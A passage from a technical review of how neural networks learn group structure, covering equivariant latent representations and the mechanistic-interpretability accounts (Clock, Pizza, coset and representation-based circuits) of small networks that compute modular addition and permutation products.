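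The older methods were harder to transfer to new images. Tonnaer and colleagues reproduced Forward-VAE's result on its original data, with an average score of 0.012 over ten runs, but could not get reasonable results on their own data sets. Quessard and colleagues' method did fairly well on the aeroplane and the rotated objects but poorly on the square and the arrow.

### Learning from unlabelled changes

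All of these methods use labels that identify the action or transformation. Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge (2025), in *Equivariance by Contrast*, remove this requirement. Their model needs to know only that several pairs of pictures show the same change, such as a turn by the same unknown angle. For each group of pairs, the training works as follows:

1. Encode the pictures from before and after the change.
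2. Find the matrix R̂ that best maps the "before" codes to the "after" codes, by least squares.
3. Apply R̂ to the code of another picture y that underwent the same change.
4. Use the result to pick out the correct "after" picture y′ from a large set of candidates.

If φ is the encoder, the loss is

L = −log [exp(−‖R̂φ(y) − φ(y′)‖²) / Σ exp(−‖R̂φ(y) − φ(y″)‖²)],

where y″ runs over all the candidates, including the correct one. A constant encoder places every candidate at the same distance, so it can do no better than guess. The model therefore does not need a decoder to prevent its codes from collapsing.

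Schmidt and colleagues also prove a result about what the model learns. They assume that each picture comes from a hidden vector x through a one-to-one function f, and that each change multiplies x by a matrix R(g). If the data are varied enough and the model reaches the best possible solution, then

φ(f(x)) = Lx and R̂ = L R(g) L⁻¹

for some invertible matrix L. The model thus recovers both the hidden vectors and the group representation, up to a linear change of coordinates.

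The proof compares the log-probabilities of two candidates. The denominators cancel, and expanding the squared distances leaves an expression that is linear in the predicted code, apart from a constant. With enough varied pairs of candidates, these comparisons determine the codes up to a linear map and a constant, so φ(f(x)) = Lx + b. The least-squares matrix must then map b to itself for every change. If the group leaves no vector other than zero fixed, b must be zero. Otherwise, one could shift an invariant coordinate by any amount without affecting the predictions.

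The matrix L can turn a circle into an ellipse, so the result does not guarantee correct distances between codes. However, R̂ has the same eigenvalues as R(g), so one can still recover the size of a rotation in the hidden space. The result gives matrices that compose correctly, but it does not select a decomposition of the group, so one still has to decide which transformations count as separate factors.

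In simulations, the group acted on three dimensions of the hidden vectors, and a random neural network mapped these vectors to 50-dimensional observations. The groups were rotations, rotations with reflections, and all invertible linear maps, none of which is commutative. The learned codes explained more than 99% of the variance in the hidden vectors, compared with about 60–71% for a linear encoder.

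Schmidt and colleagues also used pictures of three shapes in six sizes, with 40 orientations and 1,024 positions. Given a picture and a change, the model ranked the correct result in its top five of 20,000 candidates 99.9% of the time. Ordinary contrastive learning, which trains a model to give the two pictures in a pair similar codes, did so only 0.4% of the time. But a classifier could identify the shape and size from the new model's codes only 74% of the time, compared with almost 100% for ordinary contrastive learning. This accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% as the number of shapes and sizes increased. The model also needed far more examples of each change than the theorem requires. It used 84 pairs by default, while in theory one more than the number of latent dimensions is enough.

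### Choosing which numbers change

Many pictures contain things that a transformation should leave alone, such as the sky behind a turning aeroplane. Swarnali, Zhang and Hossain (2025), in *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations*, train a model to choose which numbers in the code should change. The model learns a mask that assigns each number to either a varying part z_v or an invariant part zᵢ. A transformation g acts only on the varying part, through a map Φ_g. Training uses pairs of pictures with a known rotation between them, and minimises

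L = ‖D(Φ_g(z_v), zᵢ) − x′‖² + ‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖² + ‖Φ_g(z_v) − z_v′‖².

D is the decoder, and the primes mark the rotated picture and its codes. The three terms measure the error in the predicted picture, the invariant part and the varying part.

The model predicted pictures of rotated handwritten digits much more accurately than an earlier method that used a split chosen by hand. Swapping the two parts between the codes for two aeroplane pictures combined the orientation of one aeroplane with the sky from the other picture.

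The separation was much less clear for the digits. A classifier that used the invariant part identified the digit correctly only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for the varying part, even though rotating a digit does not change which digit it is. Swarnali and colleagues interpret this as a success because the varying part contains the information most useful for classification. The result is also compatible with equivariance, since an entire description of a digit can rotate. But the model did not separate a digit's identity from its orientation. Bouchacourt and colleagues had similar difficulty when they trained on all ten digits.

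The loss also does not directly test whether two transformations compose correctly. Composition is automatic if Φ_g is an ordinary rotation matrix, but it is not guaranteed if Φ_g is a general neural network. Swarnali and colleagues leave compositions of transformations to future work.

*Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* instead builds the wrap-around into the coordinates. A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Here, some of its latent coordinates are angles, and each action a adds a learned amount:

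zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + Δ(zₜ, a), wrapping round at 2π.

One number is enough to represent a position on a circle because the coordinate wraps around, whereas a linear action would need two. The designers choose the circle, and the model learns how far each action moves along it. In a circular corridor with seven positions, it learned a step of 2π/7, or about 51 degrees. As in *Equivariance by Contrast*, a contrastive loss stops all the codes from collapsing to one point.

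The same approach recovered the torus for a grid that wraps around in both directions. This test was easier than learning from pictures because the input already listed the row and column separately. The paper also reports better predictions and faster learning in environments that include first-person views of three-dimensional scenes. The learned step Δ may depend on the current state, so the equation does not force an action to have the same effect everywhere, and it restricts the shape of the latent space more than it restricts the algebra.

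### What the experimenters supplied

The methods need different information about each change, and their designers fixed different parts of the answer in advance:

| Work | Information about each change | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Caselles-Dupré and colleagues | which action occurred | which part of the code each action's matrix changes |
| Quessard and colleagues | which action occurred | rotation matrices |
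| Tonnaer and colleagues | the exact transformation, for some pictures | the group, its decomposition and its matrices |
| Schmidt and colleagues | which pairs share a change | linear action, number of dimensions |
| Swarnali and colleagues | the exact rotation | the rotation group |
| *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* | which action occurred | which coordinates wrap around and which each action affects |

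*Equivariance by Contrast* assumes the least about the group, but it still needs pairs that share the same change. The scenes are also simple, most with one object or agent, and the experimenters chose changes they could apply from nearly any state and then undo.

Even a small addition to these worlds can break the group structure. If a second object on the plane blocks the disc from moving right, a step right followed by a step left no longer returns the disc to its starting point. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out that the symmetry still holds away from the obstacle, and suggest learning an approximate action from these local symmetries.

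## How small networks compute modular addition

The models described so far had a group action built into them, or training data and losses chosen so that they would learn one. Group structure also appears in small networks trained only to do arithmetic. Each network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and outputs their sum modulo n. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* and found that it places numbers on circles and adds their angles, although nothing in its loss refers to circles or rotations. Later researchers mostly agree about the circles but disagree about how the networks add the angles.

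### Delayed generalisation

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs for training and the rest for testing. The inputs were one-hot vectors, so nothing in them indicated that 5 comes after 4. For each pair, the network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and the answer with the highest score is its output.

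The network soon got all the training sums right but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Power and colleagues first reported it in transformers in 2022, and some researchers suspected that the transformer architecture caused it. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), later examples in other kinds of network overturned that view.

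Grokking depends on the amount of training data. The network of Nanda and colleagues generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the sums, but had not generalised after 40,000 passes when trained on 20% or less. Grokking also depends on regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions. Nanda and colleagues mainly used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Without any regularisation, the network memorised the training sums and never generalised.

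### Adding angles

The trained network uses sines and cosines at a few frequencies. For frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps:

1. Embed each number as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Combine the two points with the trigonometric identities
cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score
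cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc,
and add up the scores from all the frequencies.

The first step produces the clock code with 113 hours instead of twelve, and the second adds the angles by multiplying two such codes as complex numbers. The score in the third step is highest when c is the correct answer.

This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four others, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice to the starting weights, which give some frequencies an advantage.

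The second step requires multiplication, which a linear layer cannot do. The network does some of it with attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different input positions using weights that depend on the input. In this network, those weights are approximately waves in a and b, so multiplying them by the embedded sines and cosines gives products like those in the identities. Two of the four attention heads compute these products, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52, while the other two mainly amplify the embeddings. The neurons in the next layer produce most of the products at the remaining three frequencies.

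### Three plus six, modulo seven

A smaller modulus makes it easier to see why the network needs several frequencies. Modulo 7, the sum of 3 and 6 is 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6 degrees. Their cosine and sine pairs are (−0.901, 0.434) and (0.623, −0.782), which the angle-addition identities combine into (−0.22, 0.97). This point is at 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

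At this frequency the correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, so a little noise could change the result. Adding frequencies 2 and 3 separates them:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

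All the wrong answers have the same total, −1/2, because seven equally spaced points on a circle add up to zero, which makes 1 plus twice the total equal zero.

A network does not need every frequency when the modulus is larger. In the network for modulus 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those two frequencies, but −0.65 at frequency 52.

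### Removing the frequencies

Periodic patterns in the weights could be a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network relies on them by removing or replacing parts of the computation and measuring the loss. The loss is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
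| replace the scores with a weighted sum of cos w(a + b − c) at the five frequencies | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| keep only the ten directions in neuron space that hold the five cosines and five sines | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network without these directions does worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also increased the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. These results are much stronger evidence than the patterns alone, since they show that the network depends on the five frequencies. They tell us less about how it multiplies, because most of the tests concern its scores or the output of its neurons.

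Nanda and colleagues used the same five frequencies to track the circuit as it formed. They measured the loss when they kept only these frequencies, and the training loss when they removed them. For about 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums without using the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, although its test loss hardly changed. The test loss then fell suddenly as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. The trigonometric circuit therefore formed well before the jump in accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later account in which the two solutions compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one.

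Nanda and colleagues found variations of this algorithm in every network they trained with weight decay that generalised, including two-layer networks and networks trained with moduli of 53 and 109. Networks regularised with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, used more frequencies, and their embeddings were not concentrated on a few.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and asked whether other networks learn it. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, including some with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight. Constant attention can add the two embedded points but cannot multiply them.

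The point halfway between the two embedded numbers is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction is half the angle of the sum, or the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The algorithm finds the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on, much like finding which slice of a pizza it is in. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza.

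To get from half the angle to the whole angle, the network can use absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can compute an absolute value, since |x| is the sum of what two such neurons give for x and −x. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The first factor is the only difference from the Clock, and it makes the sum hard to recover when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the pairs have different sums (8 and 10). An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers still produce low scores.

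Other frequencies can make up for this. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the factor is 0.22 at frequency 1, 0.90 at frequency 2 and 0.62 at frequency 3. The correct answer scores 1.75 in total, and no wrong answer scores more than 0.22. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, all three factors are 1 and the correct answer scores 3. In the Clock, the correct answer scores 3 for both sums.

Zhong and colleagues measured this difference with a metric called distance irrelevance, which is close to 1 if the correct answer's score does not depend on a − b and close to 0 if the score depends on little else. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with standard attention. They also measured gradient symmetricity, which is how similarly a score responds to small changes in the first and second embeddings. It was 99% with constant attention and 33% with standard attention. When they kept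 only one circle of the constant-attention network's embedding, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the resulting scores and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from constant to standard. The learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and in wider networks the change came closer to standard attention. But the architecture does not fully determine the algorithm, since after several tries they also found a Pizza in a wide transformer with standard attention.

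Many networks fit neither the Clock nor the Pizza description. Among transformers that answered every validation sum correctly, only 34% of the one-layer models and at most 12% of the deeper ones had embeddings that met the criterion for circles. Some embeddings formed a line or a more complicated curve in three dimensions. The criterion is strict, since each of the four main directions of variation must contain almost exactly one frequency. A network with several circles of equal size could fail because those directions are mixtures of circles. Even so, perfect accuracy does not guarantee the clean circles that Nanda and colleagues found.

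*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) supports the Clock's output formula. Its networks, trained on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules, had a distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990 under every rule. The paper also shows that a good fit can be misleading, because the Clock's waves explain 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza scores, and vice versa. However, these tests cover only the scores, and networks with the same scores can compute them differently.

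### A scheme like the Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more general algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, since 91 = 7 × 13, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 with remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13. Each remainder narrows the candidates to an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and 10 is the only number in both sets.

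A neuron whose frequency divides the modulus can pick out a coset exactly. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the neuron's wave repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. These numbers form a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no divisors besides 1 and itself, so its numbers cannot be grouped this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together when arranged on a circle according to one frequency.

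In the table for 3 + 6, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4. The numbers in each set are neighbours on that frequency's circle, and only the correct answer, 2, is in all three sets.

The comparison also explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues suppose that a network chooses m frequencies at random and adds up the Clock's scores, so that the correct answer scores m. They prove that, with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores at least δm less if

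m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a 10% margin with modulus 113, while a modulus ten times as large needs six. In the networks McCracken and colleagues trained, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding were an exception, using about n/2 frequencies. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduced the number, but the researchers do not know why.

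They also examined individual neurons in transformers and in multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without attention. Before the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, most neurons in the first layer were close to

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ),

where f is the neuron's frequency and φ and ψ are its phases, which determine where the two waves peak. They call these simple neurons. Such a neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and contains no products of the two. In many of the networks, replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. Products did appear in later layers of deeper transformers.

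The approximate-coset description is looser than the fits to neurons, because an approximate coset can be any run of neighbours on a circle, and a wave is positive on exactly such a run. Almost any network of single-frequency neurons therefore fits the description, whether it multiplies embeddings or averages them. Better evidence for the comparison with the theorem comes from networks trained with modulus 66, which tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. However, they often learned only one such frequency, and the theorem requires several to identify the answer. The proposal also concerns small networks, whereas the much larger language model that Feucht and colleagues studied computes an ordinary sum and then reduces it.

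### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), arguing that the networks described as Clock and Pizza have nearly the same internal geometry. They compared four architectures on addition modulo 59. Two were the transformers of Zhong and colleagues, one with constant attention and one with standard attention. The other two were multilayer perceptrons, one of which adds the two embeddings while the other concatenates them.

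Their theorem considers all the simple neurons at one frequency. Write α for 2πfa/n and β for 2πfb/n. If each neuron has the same phase φ for both numbers, its value is

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ) = (cos α + cos β) cos φ − (sin α + sin β) sin φ.

The two quantities in brackets are the same for every neuron and only the phase differs, so the neurons' joint activity depends only on the point (cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β), however many neurons there are. This point is the sum of the two embedded points, and it fills a disc as a and b vary.

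If a neuron has different phases φ and ψ, its value is

cos α cos φ − sin α sin φ + cos β cos ψ − sin β sin ψ.

The four shared quantities are now cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β. They describe one circle for a and another for b, which together form a torus. If the phases vary as the theorem assumes, the neurons almost surely span both dimensions in the first case and all four in the second. In practice, though, if the phases were nearly equal, the torus would be so flat that it looked like a disc.

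Neither case allows the Clock's circle, in which all pairs with the same sum share a point. A layer of simple neurons must pass the parallelogram test from the coloured shapes, which here means that its codes for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as its codes for (0, 1) and (1, 0). On the Clock's circle, the first two codes are the points for 0 and 2, which do not add up to twice the point for 1, the code for both other pairs. The theorem excludes the Clock at this layer by assuming simple neurons, so the argument depends on whether real neurons are simple.

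Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the prediction in several ways:

- **Dimensions.** They downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. At one frequency, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in each network's first-layer neurons, and the points formed a disc. The multilayer perceptron that concatenates its inputs needed four dimensions of about equal size.
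- **Phases.** A simple neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b. In 703 trained networks of each architecture, most neurons in both kinds of transformer peaked on or near this line, while those in the concatenating network were spread widely. A statistical distance between the two kinds of transformer was about 0.02 to 0.03, compared with at least 0.17 between either of them and the concatenating network.
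- **Holes.** A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. Software that counts these features mostly found discs in the first layer of the transformers and of the network that adds embeddings, and tori in the concatenating network. Later layers had circles or discs, but the method often misses small holes.

These results are good evidence that standard attention does not usually produce the Clock's circle in the first layer of neurons; even the published Clock network has a disc there. The results do not show that the two kinds of transformer are identical. Gradient symmetricity still separates them clearly, with a statistical distance of 0.78, although some individual networks overlap. This metric involves small changes to the embeddings that no pair of numbers produces, so two networks can differ on it even if their neurons form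 the same shape on real inputs. By the same metrics, both kinds of transformer are far from the network that simply adds embeddings, even though all three usually have a disc.

Some first-layer neurons in transformers with standard attention also contain products of waves in a and b before their non-linear step. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as a sign that attention does a small part of the multiplication, which is consistent with the two multiplying heads that Nanda and colleagues found. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports such products in a model that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. Attention in that model supplies the separate sines and cosines, and the products appear in the next layer, before its non-linear step.

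### Where the homomorphism appears

The pairs of shifts that add s to the first number and t to the second form the direct product Zₙ × Zₙ. Whether the network contains a homomorphism depends on what these shifts do at each stage. The answers below are for idealized circuits, which trained networks only approximate.

Adding s to a number rotates its point in the embedding by ws, as on the clock, and the map from shifts to rotations is a homomorphism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the rotation rule as a lemma, χ(x + s) = χ(s)χ(x), where χ(x) is the point for x written as a complex number. The embedding does not add a and b, because their points are still separate at this stage.

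On the torus, shifting a rotates one plane and shifting b rotates the other. This is a linear symmetry-based disentangled representation of the two numbers, as Higgins and colleagues define it. The separation is not very surprising, because the concatenating network receives the two numbers in separate parts of its input.

Adding s to both numbers rotates every point on the disc by ws, but there is no such rule for adding s to only one of them. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a point because the disc records only the sum of the two embedded points. Adding 1 to the first number of each pair gives (1, 1) and (2, 0), which have different points, so the full group cannot act on the disc. Using several frequencies does not help, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a point at every frequency.

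Adding s to a and t to b should shift the whole list of output scores by s + t places. The map from (s, t) to s + t is a homomorphism from Zₙ × Zₙ to Zₙ. The Clock's scores shift in exactly this way, but the Pizza's do so only in part, because their size at each frequency also depends on a − b.

| Stage | Add s to a only | Add s to both a and b |
|---|---|---|
| embedding | the point for a rotates by ws | both points rotate by ws |
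| torus | one plane rotates by ws | both planes rotate by ws |
| disc | the old point does not determine the new one | the disc rotates by ws |
| Clock scores | move s places | move 2s places |
| Pizza scores | move s places and change in size at each frequency | move 2s places |

If the network's final answers are all correct, they obey the homomorphism, but so would a lookup table's. The embedding is more informative. Its five circles represent 113 numbers in ten dimensions, and a single matrix can add one to any of them by rotating each circle. Most other ways of assigning ten-dimensional vectors to the numbers have no such matrix.

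## How small networks compute other group operations

Addition gives the same result in either order, so a network can add modulo 113 with rotations of a few circles, which also commute. Permutations generally do not commute, so a network that receives permutations a and b and must output ab (b applied first, then a) needs more than rotation angles. Researchers have proposed three explanations of how small networks trained on this task do it, based largely on the same architecture and the same group.

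### Scoring answers by the trace

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Their algorithm uses an irreducible representation ρ of the group:

1. Embed a and b as the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

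Because ρ preserves composition, the score equals tr ρ(abc⁻¹). In suitable coordinates, the matrices of a finite group preserve length, so no diagonal entry exceeds 1, and the trace of a d × d matrix equals d only for the identity matrix. If different group elements have different matrices, the score equals d only when abc⁻¹ is the identity element, which means c = ab. For a cyclic group, the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the Clock's score is a special case.

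The six permutations of three objects are the smallest example where order matters. Place the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, with one corner at (1, 0). Each permutation is then a symmetry of the triangle, and so a 2×2 matrix. Let a be the turn by 120 degrees and b the reflection that leaves the corner at (1, 0) in place and swaps the other two:

- ρ(a) has rows (−0.5, −0.866) and (0.866, −0.5).
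- ρ(b) has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1).
- ρ(a)ρ(b) has rows (−0.5, 0.866) and (0.866, 0.5).
- ρ(b)ρ(a) has rows (−0.5, −0.866) and (−0.866, 0.5).

Both products are reflections, but they swap different pairs of corners. The sign representation, which sends a permutation to 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if it takes an odd number, can also contribute to the scores:

| Candidate c | abc⁻¹ | Trace | Sign | Total |
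|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | does nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| the other two swaps, including ba | a turn | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| the two turns and doing nothing | a swap | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The sign alone cannot identify the answer, because all three swaps have the same sign, but it increases the right answer's lead from 2 to 3.

Chughtai and colleagues looked for this algorithm in a network with one hidden layer, trained on the 120 permutations of five objects. It used two irreducible representations, the sign and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation. The standard representation comes from the 5×5 matrices that permute five coordinates, restricted to vectors whose coordinates add up to zero. Several results supported the proposal:

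- **Scores.** The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Replacing the real scores with this approximation reduced the test loss by 70%.
- **Embeddings.** The embeddings lay in a space of 17 dimensions out of a possible 120. Sixteen correspond to the entries of a 4×4 matrix and one to the sign.
- **Neurons.** Seven neurons used only the sign, 119 used only the standard representation, and the remaining two never fired.
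- **Removal.** Removing the part of the neurons' output that matched the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not change it.

The explanation is weakest on the multiplication step. The matrix ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons, and most of the rest came from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. Chughtai and colleagues showed how neurons multiply two signs, but not how a layer that adds its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero could multiply two 4×4 matrices.

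Chughtai and colleagues found similar evidence for seven groups in all, in networks with and without attention. These were the cyclic groups of order 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. But networks trained on the same group often used different representations. On the group of all permutations of five objects, networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. The researchers had expected the two to be about equally common because they have the same dimension.

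### Circuits built on cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are subsets of a group that are themselves groups. For example, the 24 permutations of five objects that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same group element gives a coset. Following each of those 24 permutations with the same permutation that sends 1 to 5 gives the coset of all 24 permutations that send 1 to 5.

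A neuron adds a number L(a), which depends on the first permutation, to a number R(b), which depends on the second, and then replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Stander and colleagues noticed that L and R each took only a few values, each corresponding to one coset of some subgroup.

Such a neuron can test whether ab sends 1 to 5. This happens when b sends 1 to some position k and a sends k to 5. Give the five positions the numbers t₁ to t₅, for instance 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and set

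L(a) = tⱼ, where a sends j to 5,
R(b) = −tₖ, where b sends 1 to k.

The sum is zero exactly when j = k, so the neuron outputs zero whenever ab sends 1 to 5. For other products, the neuron fires if the sum is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed fires if it is negative. If either neuron fires, ab does not send 1 to 5, and the output layer lowers the scores of the 24 permutations that do. There are 25 such tests, one for each starting position and destination. Every wrong answer sends at least one object to a place that a test has ruled out, so only the right answer keeps its full score.

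The network computes the sign in the same way, using the even and odd permutations as cosets. A pair of neurons computes |sgn(a) − sgn(b)|, which equals 1 − sgn(ab).

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. More than 99.2% of neurons met a criterion for concentrating on the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that failed the criterion left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects. The researchers found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, beyond multiplying signs.

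They also tested their explanation by making changes to the networks that it predicted would matter. Reversing the sign of L alone reduced the accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs of both L and R did no harm. Letting each neuron output the absolute value of its sum, instead of replacing negative sums with zero, cut the loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argued that an absolute value lets a single neuron carry out a complete coset test, and that the trace algorithm does not predict this improvement. McCracken and colleagues later described this work as refuting the claim that the trace algorithm is universal.

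### Why both explanations fit the same networks

Suppose every coset test that fires subtracts the same amount. The score of c then depends on how many objects c and ab send to the same place, which is the number that abc⁻¹ leaves in place. This number is the trace of the permutation matrix for abc⁻¹, since each object left in place puts a 1 on the diagonal. The standard representation is restricted to vectors whose entries add up to zero. This removes one direction that every permutation leaves fixed, so its trace is one less than the count. With three objects, the counts are 3, 1 and 0, and the standard representation's traces are 2, 0 and −1. Subtracting the same number from every score does not change the answer, so a network whose output scores match the traces could be either multiplying matrices or counting shared cosets.

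Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure in the weights that accounts for both observations. They call it a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of ρ permute. The three corners of the triangle are one example. The corners of a tetrahedron form a ρ-set for permutations of four objects, and five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions form one for permutations of five objects.

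In their account, each neuron corresponds to a pair of corners, u and v, and all the neurons share a fixed vector p. Up to scale, a neuron has

L(a) = u·ρ(a)p,
R(b) = −p·ρ(b)v,
and the output weight −u·ρ(c)v for each candidate c.

Since ρ(a) permutes the corners, L(a) is the dot product of p with whichever corner a sends to u. It therefore takes at most one value per corner, and these values are the numbers tⱼ in the coset test. Wu and colleagues prove that a function on the group has this form if it uses only one irreducible representation and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup. Chughtai and colleagues had observed the first property, and Stander and colleagues the second. Neither property implies the other. In the example with five objects, the coset test works for any five different numbers, but the neuron stays within the standard representation only if the numbers add up to zero,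 as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 do.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, had already found signs of both matrix representations and cosets in one network. They penalised long connections between neurons to make a network trained on permutations of four objects sparse. Only nine embedding neurons remained active, which they linked to the nine entries of a 3×3 matrix representation. They also matched eight of the nine to subgroups or cosets. The ninth encoded the sign of the permutation, which is a separate representation, so the match with a 3×3 matrix is not exact.

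Wu and colleagues' account also specifies how the neurons combine. Write ReLU(x) for x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Adding up the neurons for all pairs of corners gives

score(c) = −Σ (u·ρ(c)v) ReLU(u·ρ(a)p − p·ρ(b)v).

Now replace u with ρ(a)u and v with ρ(b⁻¹)v. The sum does not change, because the matrices only permute the corners and every pair still appears once:

score(c) = −Σ (u·ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v) ReLU(p·(u − v)).

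The inputs now appear only in the product a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c = ab. The correct answer therefore leads the others by the same margin for every pair of inputs, unlike in the Pizza algorithm. The scores are also equivariant in each input separately. Replacing a with ga and b with bh gives gch the score that c had before.

For the triangle, take corners at distance 1 from the centre and choose p so that its dot products with them are 1, 0 and −1. The three accounts give these scores:

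| Candidate c | Trace | Objects sent to the same place as by ab | ρ-set circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| the three that differ from ab by a swap | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 and −1 |
| the two that differ from ab by a turn | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All three pick the right answer, but the ρ-set circuit gives different scores to wrong answers that the other two treat alike. Rearranging its formula shows how close it is to the trace algorithm:

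score(c) = tr(ρ(c⁻¹)ρ(a)Mρ(b)),

where M is a matrix that depends only on p and the corners. If M were the identity, this would be exactly the trace algorithm. In the triangle example, M stretches one direction by 1.5 and shrinks the perpendicular direction to 0.5. Real scores can therefore correlate strongly with the traces without equalling them. The embedding also needs less information than the trace algorithm supposes, since L(a) involves only the vector ρ(a)p and not the whole matrix ρ(a).

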